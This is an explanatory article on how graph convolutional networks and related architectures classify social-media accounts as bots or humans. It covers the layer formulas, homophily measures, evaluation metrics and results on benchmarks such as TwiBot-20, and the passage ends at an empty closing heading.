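# Graph convolutional networks for classifying social-network users, and the role of neighbourhood data in bot detection

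## How a graph convolutional network classifies accounts

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that labels the nodes of a graph using each node's own features and those of the nodes it shares an edge with. In a graph of a social network, the nodes represent accounts and the edges represent links between them, such as one account following another. User classification sorts these accounts into classes, which can be almost anything for which labels exist, such as gender, political stance, or whether a streamer uses explicit content. Since 2019, a good deal of the work has focused on distinguishing accounts run by people from accounts run by software.

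Researchers disagree about whether data on an account's neighbours is worth the effort of collecting. The account's own profile and posts may be enough to identify it as a bot, and some researchers would rather look for groups of accounts that act together than ask whether an account is automated.

### Bots and coordinated accounts

A bot is an account run mainly by software, though published definitions differ on how much of the control software must have. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, count any account that algorithms control in part, while Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, requires software to be "predominantly or completely" in control. If someone writes half of an account's posts and leaves a program to send the rest, the account is a bot under the first definition but probably not under the second.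 According to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), writers have also applied "bot" to web scrapers and recommender systems, and have confused how a system works, what it does on a platform and what its owner wants from it.

Bots are not necessarily harmful. Yang and colleagues list some that pass on disaster information, circulate research papers and deliver health advice. They also cite a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, which makes bots a minority class and matters for scoring detectors.

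Coordinated accounts are accounts that act together under a common plan, whether software or people run them. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) break coordination into actors, actions and intent, and point out that an outsider can usually observe only the actions. Their definition is broader in that it also includes fans who converge on a hashtag without agreeing to. They also treat authenticity and harm as separate. Protesters in the Arab Spring hid their identities and were mostly harmless, while some hate groups organise openly under their own names.

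Accounts can be automated, coordinated or both. A botnet under one operator is both, a lone bot that reposts weather warnings is only automated, and a team of paid trolls typing by hand is only coordinated.

### What there is to know about an account

*TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) is a labelled dataset of Twitter accounts that divides the information about each account into text, profile fields and neighbourhood. It includes each account's latest 200 posts, 38 profile fields (such as follower count and whether Twitter had verified the account), followers, and the accounts it follows. Feng, Wan and colleagues define bot detection as learning a function from these inputs to 0 for a human or 1 for a bot.

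A neural network takes numbers as input, so a language model turns text into a vector, counts go in as they are or rescaled, and yes/no fields become ones and zeros. *HOFA* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2023), a bot detector for Twitter, joins an encoding of the profile description to the numerical and yes/no fields in this way. The resulting row of numbers is the account's features. The account's links to its neighbourhood, the accounts directly connected to it, are entered separately as edges.

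Researchers choose what counts as an edge. In a follow graph, a directed edge records that one account follows another. In an interaction graph, edges record reposts, replies, mentions or quotes. A similarity network joins accounts that behave alike, even if neither has followed or mentioned the other. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which two accounts get an edge if both reposted the same post, used the same hashtag or shared the same web address, and the edge's weight increases with each match. Datasets differ in the relationships they cover. TwiBot-20 has only follows between accounts, *MGTAB* (2023) has seven types of relationship, and *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) has fourteen, among accounts, posts, lists and hashtags.

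### One layer

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the layer that most later work starts from:

H′ = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H W )

H is a table with one row per account and one column per feature. In the first layer, it contains the account features. A is the adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever two accounts share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Ã is A with 1s added down the diagonal, which gives every account an edge to itself (a self-loop). D̃ is a diagonal matrix holding each account's number of edges, including the self-loop. W is a matrix of weights, adjusted in training and shared by all accounts, that combines the feature columns into new ones. The function σ is non-linear, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. H′ is the new table, again with one row per account.

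For a single account i the same thing reads

h′ᵢ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼ W / √(dᵢ dⱼ) )

where j runs over i itself and its neighbours, and d is the number of edges with the self-loop.

Without the self-loop, an account's new row would be computed only from its neighbours' features. Dividing by √(dᵢ dⱼ) compensates for the enormous differences in how many links accounts have. If the layer only summed the rows, an account with ten thousand followers would end up with numbers thousands of times larger than those of an account with three. The division also shrinks the contribution of neighbours with very many links, which seems right because a link to a celebrity is weak evidence about an account.

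The name comes from image recognition, where a convolution applies the same small set of weights around every pixel. Kipf and Welling derived their formula by simplifying a more general theory of filters on graphs. An intermediate version kept the self-loop outside the normalisation, as I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the matrix that leaves a table unchanged when multiplied by it. Each application of that operator can as much as double a signal, so repeated applications can make the numbers grow very large. Moving the self-loop inside the normalisation fixed this and also raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.5% on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers joined by citations.

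### A worked example

In this example, four accounts each have one feature, a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Account a scores 0.5, the most ambiguous value. It has edges to b (0.9), c (0.9) and d (0.1), and b and c also share an edge. The example leaves out W and σ so that only the averaging remains.

Counting self-loops, a has 4 edges, b and c have 3 each, and d has 2. The new score of a is therefore

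0.5/√(4·4) + 0.9/√(4·3) + 0.9/√(4·3) + 0.1/√(4·2) = 0.125 + 0.260 + 0.260 + 0.035 = 0.680.

For b and c, which have identical positions in the graph, the sum is 0.9/3 + 0.9/3 + 0.5/√12 = 0.744. For d it is 0.1/2 + 0.5/√8 = 0.227. The later columns show the results of applying the same step again, and then of repeating it indefinitely.

| Account | Start | Edges with self-loop | One layer | Two layers | Limit |
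|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 4 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| b, c | 0.9 | 3 | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.615 |
| d | 0.1 | 2 | 0.227 | 0.354 | 0.502 |

Account a's score rose because two of its three neighbours look suspicious and the layer blends their scores with its own. Account a's behaviour did not change. Part of the rise is an artefact of the normalisation. A plain average over a and its neighbours would give 0.6, but the layer's result is 0.08 higher because the weights in a's sum add up to 1.18 rather than 1 (for d they add up to only 0.85). Normalising by the square roots of both degrees tilts the result slightly towards well-connected accounts.

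Li, Han and Wu (2018) showed in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* that this step is a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique for evening out values across a mesh or network. They argue that smoothing is the main reason GCNs work, because it gives nodes in a densely connected cluster similar features, which makes them easy to classify together. On Cora, with 20 labelled papers per class, a plain two-layer network classified 55.9% of papers correctly and a two-layer GCN classified 79.8%.

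Smoothing makes an account's score more like its neighbours' even when they are a different kind of account. If a has the features of a bot and b, c and d have those of ordinary people, the same sum pulls a's score down towards theirs. Ye and colleagues designed HOFA to address this problem.

### Stacking layers, and training with few labels

A second layer works on the output of the first. In that output, a's row already includes information from b and c, so adding a share of a's row to d's also brings in information from two accounts that d has no edge to. This is why d's value rises from 0.1 to 0.227 and then to 0.354. A network with K layers uses information from accounts up to K steps away.

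Adding more layers soon stops helping. Li and colleagues proved that if smoothing is repeated indefinitely, the values of all the nodes in a connected part of the graph come to depend only on how many edges each has. This is usually called over-smoothing. In the last column of the table, a has the highest score of the four, though it started in the middle, only because it has the most edges. Kipf and Welling got their best results on citation networks with two or three layers, and found that beyond seven the network became hard to train unless each layer also passed its input straight through to the next.

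Their standard classifier has two:

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁ )

Here X holds the account features, Â is short for D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), and W₀ and W₁ are the two sets of weights. For bot detection, the last layer produces two numbers per account, one for each class. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so outputs of 2 for "bot" and 0 for "human" become 0.88 and 0.12.

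Training compares these probabilities with the known labels. For each labelled account, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The account above adds 0.13 to the loss if it is a bot and 2.13 if it is a person. Gradient descent then adjusts W₀ and W₁ in small steps to reduce the total loss.

Only labelled accounts enter that total. Unlabelled accounts still influence the weights, because their features are included in the sums for nearby labelled accounts. Learning from a few labels and many unlabelled examples is called semi-supervised learning. It suits bot detection because labelling accounts takes much more human effort than downloading them. On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, Kipf and Welling used 60 labels and classified 79.0% of their test papers correctly. In TwiBot-20, only 11,826 of the 229,573 accounts have labels;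 Feng and colleagues released the rest to keep the follow graph dense.

Without the two copies of Â, the formula describes an ordinary two-layer neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that classifies each account by its own features. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) treats the two models as a matched pair. Comparing them is a clean ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. Any difference in accuracy comes from the edges. On Pubmed, Kipf and Welling measured 71.4% accuracy without the edges, and including them added 7.6 percentage points. On Cora, the edges added 26 points.

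The basic layer has two limitations on social networks. It assumes undirected edges, so it treats "a follows b" and "b follows a" as the same. It also uses the same weight matrix W for every edge, whether a follow or a reply. The relational GCN (R-GCN) removes this second limitation by learning separate weights for each kind of edge.

### Accounts that were not there during training

In Kipf and Welling's experiments, the training graph included the test papers with their features and citations, but not their labels. This is transductive learning, in which the model predicts missing labels on a graph it has had from the start. In inductive learning, the model trains on some nodes and then classifies others that were absent during training. A platform that wants to screen new sign-ups needs inductive learning. Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, note that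 some inductive studies split one graph into training and test parts, while others test on an entirely different graph. The second test is presumably harder.

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, built GraphSAGE for the inductive case. For each node it

1. draws a random sample of fixed size from the neighbours;
2. combines the sampled rows into one, for instance by taking their mean;
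3. sets that combined row beside the node's own row, without mixing the two;
4. multiplies by a weight matrix, applies the non-linear function and rescales the result to length one.

Then it repeats the procedure for the next step outward. Earlier methods mostly trained a separate vector for every node, so they had no vector for a new node. GraphSAGE learns a rule for combining rows that applies to any account with features and neighbours. Hamilton and colleagues also wrote an inductive version of the GCN, which takes the plain mean over a node and its sampled neighbours. They found that the separation in step 3 improved results markedly. In the worked example, a would keep its own 0.5 next to a neighbours' mean of 0.633, and the weights could treat the two differently.

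A graph convolutional network cannot classify a new account from its profile alone. Suppose a new account e links to a, which is already linked to b, c and d. A two-layer network needs the features of all five accounts, and on a real platform the number needed grows quickly. GraphSAGE limits it by sampling 25 neighbours at one step and 10 at the other, so the outer ring has at most 250 accounts, but the sampled accounts' data still has to be collected. In *LMBot*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that classifying 20 new accounts from TwiBot-20 with a two-step network meant collecting 552 further accounts, which they estimated would take about 400 seconds through Twitter's data interface. A language model that read only the 20 accounts' own text and profile fields took about 60 milliseconds. The interface also returned only 20 randomly chosen neighbours per query, so an account's score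 could depend on which neighbours were returned.

A new account may have no neighbours. Its only edge is then its self-loop, with weight 1, and the GCN layer reduces to an ordinary neural-network layer. Dehkordi and Zehmakan group detection methods by when they can be used. Several sign-ups from one internet address can reveal fake accounts at registration, and a run of rejected friend requests can reveal them soon afterwards. An account's position in the graph becomes useful only once the account has built up connections.

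### Homophily and heterophily

Averaging over neighbours helps most obviously when neighbours are of the same kind. Homophily is the tendency of linked accounts to have the same label, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. (Heterogeneity is a different matter, as *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) takes care to point out: a heterogeneous graph has several types of node or edge, whatever the labels.)

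The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges that join two accounts with the same label:

h = (number of edges whose two ends have the same label) / (number of edges)

A value near 1 means strong homophily, and a value near 0 means strong heterophily. Computing the same share over a single account's neighbours shows how closely that account matches them.

Edge homophily misleads when one class dominates. Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, give the case of a graph in which 99% of nodes belong to one class. Join the nodes entirely at random and about 98% of edges will still connect two nodes with the same label, although the links carry no information about the labels. Bots are usually a minority, so the objection applies directly. Their remedy is class-insensitive homophily:

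ĥ = 1/(C − 1) · Σₖ max( 0, hₖ − nₖ/n )

C is the number of classes, nₖ/n is the share of all accounts that belong to class k, and hₖ is the share of class k accounts' links that go to accounts in the same class. A class adds to the measure only to the extent that its members link to each other more than its size would predict. The measure is near 0 both when links are random and when heterophily is strong, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish the two cases.

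Suppose that in the worked example a, b and c are bots and d is a person. Three of the four edges join two bots, so edge homophily is 0.75, which seems high. The bots have seven link-ends, six of which lead to other bots, so their hₖ is 0.857, which is 0.107 above the expected 0.75. The person has no same-label links and contributes nothing, so ĥ = 0.107.

*Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) shows that even this measure ignores differences in how many links nodes have, and can reach 0.5 on graphs with no real homophily. Luan and colleagues also list an adjusted version that corrects for those differences. It takes edge homophily, subtracts the value expected from the number of links each class has, and rescales the result. For the four accounts, the adjusted value is −0.143. The same graph is therefore strongly homophilous, barely homophilous or slightly heterophilous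 depending on the formula, so any claim that bots do or don't link to bots needs to state the measure used.

A homophily score does not reliably predict whether the edges will help. Luan and colleagues carefully tuned a GCN and the same model without edges, then ran both on a range of graphs, including four social networks whose homophily values came from Lim and colleagues.

| Network | Label to predict | Edge homophily | ĥ | GCN accuracy | Edge-free twin |
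|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genius | a mark on the account | 0.618 | 0.080 | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| twitch-gamers | explicit content | 0.545 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| Penn94 | reported gender | 0.470 | 0.046 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| pokec | reported gender | 0.445 | 0.000 | 70.3% | 62.1% |

The edges lowered performance only in the social network with the highest edge homophily, and they added eight points in the one with an ĥ of zero. The gender results are probably due to friends of friends being informative where friends are not. Lim and colleagues explain that some people strongly prefer linking to one gender, regardless of their own, so two people who share such a friend tend to be of the same gender. A two-layer GCN can use this information because it combines data from friends of friends. Heterophily is therefore a warning sign for a GCN, but testing whether the edges help requires comparing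 the GCN with the same model without edges.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy, the share of accounts a detector labels correctly, is misleading when bots are rare. TwiBot-22 contains 860,057 humans and 139,943 bots, so a detector that labels every account human is 86% accurate but finds no bots.

F1 looks only at how well the detector handles the bot class. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, recall is the share of bots that get flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

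F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots labelled correctly and the share of humans labelled correctly, so each class counts equally whatever its size.

In a sample of 1,000 accounts, 140 of them bots, a detector might flag 100 accounts, 70 of them correctly. It would label 900 accounts correctly, for an accuracy of 90%, even though it misses half the bots. Its precision is 0.70 and its recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.58. Its balanced accuracy is about 73%, the mean of the 50% of bots and 96.5% of other accounts that it labels correctly.

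F1, by contrast, can be misleadingly high when most accounts in a dataset are bots, as in several older datasets. The midterm-18 benchmark (a public labelled dataset for comparing detectors) has 42,446 bots and 8,092 humans. Calling every account a bot there gives an accuracy of 84% and an F1 of 0.91, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Calling every account human on TwiBot-22 also gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

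## The case for judging an account together with its neighbours

Researchers who build graph-based detectors, which use the links between accounts as well as account features, argue that an account's own record is easy to fake. An operator can fill in a believable profile and copy posts that people wrote, and a group of bots can pass inspection when each account is checked separately. On this view, a detector needs data on how the accounts connect.

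### Disguise and community

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, describe two challenges in bot detection, which they call disguise and community. A disguised bot resembles a real user. Their evidence comes from Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, who describes Twitter accounts with stolen names and photographs that mix a few malicious posts into many harmless ones. Cresci distinguishes three waves of bots. First-wave bots, up to about 2011, had sparse profiles and few connections. Second-wave bots had detailed profiles and often followed one another, which made the botnets easy to pick out. Third-wave bots, from about 2016, have many real friends and followers. In an experiment, hundreds of tech-savvy crowdworkers recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones 24% of the time.

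The community challenge concerns bots that look genuine individually but work as a group. Feng and colleagues take their example from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), which describes bots in the 2014 mayoral election in Rome. A marketing firm working for one of the runners-up ran almost 1,000 automated accounts. They had full profiles with stolen photos and thousands of followers, and they posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate posted something, they all reposted it within minutes. When the researchers checked later, Twitter had suspended 4.6% of these accounts, compared with 99% of a group of crude bots that sent scam links. The researchers compared each account that had reposted the candidate with all the others, and certified about half as bots.

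Feng and colleagues address disguise by giving the detector as much information as possible about the account itself, in the hope that an operator cannot fake all of it at once. They address the challenge of community by adding the links between accounts, and only this step needs neighbourhood data.

Most of the Rome bots' followers and friends were real people, so averaging over their neighbours would have made them look more human. The timing of their reposts revealed them as bots, but a follow graph does not record it. Cresci also points out that the accounts in a botnet share an operator but need not be connected to each other in the social network. Averaging over follows seems better suited to the second wave, whose bots followed one another. Feng and colleagues' design also allows other kinds of link, if a dataset supplies them.

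### The first detector to use graph convolution

Ali Alhosseini, Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2019), in *Detect Me If You Can*, applied graph convolution to detecting spam bots, to their knowledge for the first time. They hypothesised that a detector needs the social graph as well as account features. The first author describes the experiment in full in a doctoral thesis, *Classification, Prediction and Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks on Online Social Media* (Alhosseini Almodarresi Yasin, 2023).

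The data came from another group's 2013 study of Twitter spammers, the only bot dataset the researchers found that recorded followers and followings. It has 1,000 bots, 10,000 people and 2,342,816 links, nearly 95% of which join two people. Counting links in both directions, 4% of the bots' links lead to other bots and the rest lead to people. Compared with the bots' 9% share of the accounts, that 4% suggests they avoided one another, but compared with their 3% share of all link-ends, it suggests a slight preference for one another.

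Each account had six features: its age in days, the length of its name, and its numbers of likes, posts, followers and accounts followed. The layer is close to GraphSAGE and, like it, keeps the account's own features separate from the mean of its neighbours' features. Averaging them all together would have made most bots on this graph resemble their human neighbours.

The researchers compared this network with an MLP trained only on the six features and with belief propagation, an older algorithm that uses only the links. Belief propagation passes estimates of each account's probable label from neighbour to neighbour through the graph. All scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

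| Method | Input | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | features | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Belief propagation | links | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Graph network | both | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Each macro score is the average of the score for bots and the score for people. Labelling every account a person would give a macro F1 of 0.48 on this dataset, only a little below the score for belief propagation. Adding the links to the features raised macro F1 by two points. Macro recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy, did not change. The gain came from precision, which suggests that the graph network found about as many bots as the MLP and wrongly flagged fewer people.

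The researchers prefer a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. The graph network's AUC was 0.94, which is 8 points above the MLP's according to the thesis chapter and 6 points above according to the thesis abstract. AUC reflects how well a detector ranks accounts across all cut-offs, whereas the table reflects only one, so the network may have ranked accounts much better without finding more bots at that one.

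The method transferred poorly to TwiBot-20, where Feng and colleagues later measured an accuracy of 0.681 and an F1 of 0.732. Bots are 56% of the labelled accounts in that dataset, so a detector that called every account a bot would get an F1 of about 0.72.

### BotRGCN

BotRGCN first builds a row of features from four sources, each of which supplies a quarter of the row.

Feng and colleagues' detector uses four kinds of data about each account. The first is the account's description of itself. RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text, turns the description into a vector, and a small trained layer compresses it. The second is the account's posts, which go through RoBERTa in the same way before the detector averages them into one vector. The third is a set of six numbers: followers, followings, likes, posts, days active, and characters in the screen name. The detector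 rescales each number by subtracting the mean over all accounts and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a follower count in the millions does not swamp the length of a name. The fourth is a set of eleven yes/no fields, such as whether Twitter has verified the account, whether its posts are protected, and whether it still has the default profile picture. Apart from the text encoding, Feng and colleagues deliberately designed no features by hand, leaving the network to learn which combinations matter.

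The links come in next. Whom an account follows and who follows it are different pieces of information, so the graph has two kinds of edge, "following" and "follower". Feng and colleagues then apply an R-GCN, with separate weights for the two kinds:

h′ᵢ = Θ₀ hᵢ + Σᵣ ( 1/|Nᵣ(i)| ) Σⱼ Θᵣ hⱼ

Here r runs over the two kinds of edge, Nᵣ(i) is the set of accounts that edges of kind r connect to account i, |Nᵣ(i)| is the size of that set, and j runs over its members. Θ₀ is the weight matrix for the account's own row, and Θᵣ is the weight matrix for neighbours of kind r. The layer takes a plain mean within each kind of edge, whereas the basic GCN uses square-root normalisation.

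Account a from the earlier worked example shows the effect of the separate weights. It scores 0.5, and its neighbours b, c and d score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose a follows b and c, d follows a, and training has produced weights of 0.5 for the account itself, 0.4 for accounts it follows and 0.1 for its followers. The new score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.62. If every link is reversed, so that b and c follow a and a follows d, the score becomes 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. The basic GCN gives 0.68 in both cases because it ignores direction.

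After two such layers, another small network transforms each account's row, and a softmax converts the result into probabilities for bot and human. The training loss is that of the basic GCN plus a penalty on the squared weights to discourage overfitting.

Feng and colleagues tested BotRGCN and nine earlier detectors on TwiBot-20. Four of the results show how a detector's use of links relates to its score.

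| Detector | Use of links | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali Alhosseini and colleagues | mean over neighbours | 0.681 | 0.732 |
| Random forest on profile data | none | 0.819 | 0.855 |
| SATAR | neighbourhood information among the features | 0.841 | 0.864 |
| BotRGCN | R-GCN with two kinds of edge | 0.846 | 0.871 |

BotRGCN was 2.7 points more accurate than the random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, which used only a small amount of profile data. It was half a point more accurate than SATAR, an earlier detector from the same group. BotRGCN also used a strong language model to process the posts, which the random forest did not, so the 2.7-point gap does not measure the value of the links.

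Feng and colleagues also trained BotRGCN on reduced sets of features. Every kind of feature helped, and the yes/no profile fields, which anyone can read from a single profile, contributed most. This counts slightly against the view that profiles are easy to fake. Verification probably explains much of the result, because a bot operator could hardly set that field alone. In the same experiments, two layers of R-GCN were enough, and the R-GCN did better than an ordinary GCN, a graph attention network or an MLP in its place.

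### Weighing each neighbour

An R-GCN layer gives equal weight to every account that a given account follows, whether it is a national newspaper or an obscure account created last week. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2021) set out to change this in *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers*. They argue that Twitter is heterogeneous both in the relations that connect accounts, which BotRGCN already handles, and in how much accounts influence one another, which it does not.

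Their network starts from the same account features as BotRGCN, to keep the comparison fair. The difference is in how it combines neighbours. For each kind of edge, the network computes a query vector from the account and a key vector from each neighbour. The better a neighbour's key matches the account's query, the more weight that neighbour gets:

αᵢⱼ = exp( qᵢ·kⱼ / √d ) / Σᵤ exp( qᵢ·kᵤ / √d )

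The sum in the denominator runs over all the neighbours of that kind, so the weights add up to 1, and d is the length of the vectors. The account then receives the weighted sum of its neighbours' value vectors, which are a third learned transformation of their rows. This is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The network runs eight copies of it in parallel and averages their outputs. If an account follows accounts b, c and d, and the scaled matches are 2, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. With these weights, the average of the suspicion scores above is 0.85, compared with a plain mean of 0.63.

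Next, a gate sets, number by number, how much of the neighbours' contribution to let in and how much of the account's own row to keep. A second round of attention, called a semantic attention network, then assigns one weight to each kind of edge across the whole graph and merges the results.

On TwiBot-20 this design reached an accuracy of 0.866 and an F1 of 0.882, beating BotRGCN by 2.0 and 1.1 points. To test the links' contribution, Feng and colleagues removed different kinds of edge and retrained. The full graph, with both follower and following edges, beat every reduced version, so the follower edges improved performance beyond what the following edges achieved alone.

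They also swapped out parts of the network itself:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.866 |
| Graph attention network in place of the relational transformer | 0.857 |
| GraphSAGE in its place | 0.855 |
| Plain average over the kinds of edge | 0.851 |
| No gate | 0.848 |
| Basic GCN in its place | 0.844 |

All versions score within 2.2 points of each other. Removing the gate lowers performance nearly as much as going back to the basic GCN, so much of the improvement depends on the network's ability to keep an account's own features when its neighbours would blur them.

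Feng and colleagues also examined a cluster of six real accounts and found that the attention weights between bots were generally larger than the others. They take this as a sign that the network identifies bots that act in groups. However, they chose this single cluster for illustration, and a large weight means only that the network relied heavily on a neighbour's data.

In another experiment, they trained the network with some of the edges missing and with some of the account features missing. It held up well without those edges, but performance fell sharply when they reduced the features. They conclude that detection still relies on a full analysis of the account in addition to the graph. The result about edges is useful to anyone with incomplete data, and it means that a detector built to exploit links can lose some of them without much harm.

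### Communities wider than two steps

A two-layer network uses information only from accounts within two steps of the one it is classifying, and a botnet can be much larger than that. Adding layers does not help, because of over-smoothing. In *BotCF*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that BotRGCN and their own detector both performed markedly worse with five layers. They therefore gave the network information about the wider graph as an extra set of account features.

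They compute these features before any graph convolution takes place, with a method that divides the follow graph into communities. It approximates the adjacency matrix A as a product of smaller tables with no negative entries:

A ≈ M₁ M₂ H

H has one column per account and one row per community, and each entry gives how strongly the account belongs to that community. Two accounts in the same dense cluster get similar columns even if they are five steps apart. Liu and colleagues pass the columns through a small trained layer and combine them with the encoded text and profile fields by cross-attention, in which one group of features determines the weights on another. The combined features then go into a two-layer R-GCN with following and follower edges, as in BotRGCN.

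BotCF also has two new features of the account itself. One is the number of reposts among its latest 200 posts, since bots that amplify others should repost more. The other is the average distance of its posts from their mean, after RoBERTa turns them into vectors. A program that writes from a template should produce posts that are close together. In a sample of 1,000 bots and 1,000 people from TwiBot-20, most people had fewer than 100 reposts, while many bots had more, and the bots' posts were usually less varied.

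Liu and colleagues added the community features to several existing networks to see what difference they made. These are the accuracies without and with them, averaged over three runs:

| Network | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 77.5% → 79.3% | 72.4% → 73.5% |
| Graph attention network | 83.3% → 84.0% | 78.4% → 79.1% |
| BotRGCN | 84.6% → 86.0% | 79.7% → 80.7% |
| BotCF | 85.7% → 86.5% | 80.0% → 81.3% |

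The improvement is small but consistent, between 0.7 and 1.8 points in every case. In total, BotCF is 1.9 points ahead of BotRGCN on TwiBot-20. The test set was a tenth of the labelled accounts, about 1,180, so that lead amounts to about 22 accounts. A score on a sample of that size has a standard error of about one point. Liu and colleagues did not run the relational graph transformer, whose original score on TwiBot-20 (86.6%) is about the same as BotCF's.

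Labelling every account human gives 86% accuracy on TwiBot-22, so the accuracies reported there are less impressive than they look, and F1 is the better guide. BotCF had an F1 of 0.583, compared with 0.575 for BotRGCN.

The same comparison included three methods that use only the links between accounts. On TwiBot-20 they classified between 56% and 63% of accounts correctly, barely better than calling every account a bot. On Cresci-2015, an older dataset whose bots are fake followers bought from three online shops, they classified between 94% and 98% correctly. Links alone were enough to identify accounts that existed only to follow paying customers, but were nearly useless for the more varied bots of TwiBot-20. Liu and colleagues also found that adding profile fields to the neighbour information helped more than adding either text or community features, which agrees with the feature study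 for BotRGCN.

### Neighbours when the text is no longer a clue

Language models have strengthened the disguise argument, since a bot can now write fluent, original posts. *CSC* (2026) describes a resulting conflict in the evidence, where the language points to a human but the graph or the profile still points to a bot. Detectors also use a wider range of graphs. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) lists some that link accounts through interactions a follow list does not show, join more than two accounts with a single edge, or track how the network changes over time. Newer designs still use the older layers. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025), for example, has an R-GCN or a relational graph transformer at its core.

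Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAHG*, argue that a language model can reword every message in a campaign, but the accounts will still share templates, posting schedules and reposting rules. These shared features leave patterns in the relations between accounts. They see two obstacles to using these patterns.

The first is geometric. Social networks tend to branch outward from hubs, so the number of accounts multiplies with each step. In ordinary flat space the circumference of a circle grows only in proportion to its radius, and a network that has to place accounts in that space ends up crowding the outer ones together. In hyperbolic space the circumference grows roughly exponentially, which leaves more room. Earlier hyperbolic networks used the same curvature everywhere. In SAHG the curvature depends on direction. The network represents each account by a length r and a direction u,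 a small trained component assigns a curvature scale γ(u) to that direction, and the model stretches distances between nearby directions to

sinh( γ(u)·r ) / γ(u)

where flat space would give r. At r = 3, this makes a small angle 3.3 times as wide as in flat space if γ is 1, and 10 times as wide if γ is 1.5. Training can therefore spread out the directions in which bots and people are hard to tell apart. On Fox8-23, a dataset of 1,140 bots that use language models and 1,140 people, Lu and colleagues found the bots bunched in one high-curvature direction while the people were scattered.

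The network then compares each account's direction with a few learned reference directions and condenses the result into five numbers. Three measure how far out the account lies, how clearly it belongs with one reference direction, and how closely it aligns with that direction. The other two are combinations of these.

The second obstacle is that bots link to real people, so an average over neighbours mixes bot and human evidence. In SAHG, Lu and colleagues use one channel to process only the account's own features and another to process a two-step neighbourhood average of the GraphSAGE type. Each channel produces its five numbers, which are combined only in the final classifier. Earlier designs had separated the account from its neighbours only partly. Ali Alhosseini and colleagues set the neighbours' mean beside the account's own row, BotRGCN gave that row its own weights, and the relational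 graph transformer used a gate to control the neighbours' input.

Lu and colleagues reran earlier detectors under the same conditions, with three random seeds each. Accuracy was as follows.

| Dataset | Source of the links | BotRGCN | Relational graph transformer | SAHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox8-23 | computed from account features | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| BotSim-24 | computed from account features | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
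| MGTAB | recorded on the platform | 90.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

SAHG came first on all three datasets, by margins of less than a point. Fox8-23 and BotSim-24 have no recorded links, so Lu and colleagues joined each account to the ten whose features were most similar. These edges therefore add no information beyond the accounts' own records. They can help a network compare similar accounts, but results on these two datasets cannot show that follows or reposts are worth collecting. On BotSim-24, replacing the edges with random ones lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points, which Lu and colleagues present as evidence that SAHG can tolerate an uninformative graph.

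MGTAB is the only real test of neighbourhood data here. BotRGCN's accuracy on it varied by 1.2 points between runs, more than the gap between BotRGCN and SAHG. BotRGCN also scored above the relational graph transformer, but their order was reversed on TwiBot-20. Removing the graph channel from SAHG lowered its score by half a point.

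## Why graph methods need datasets that record neighbours

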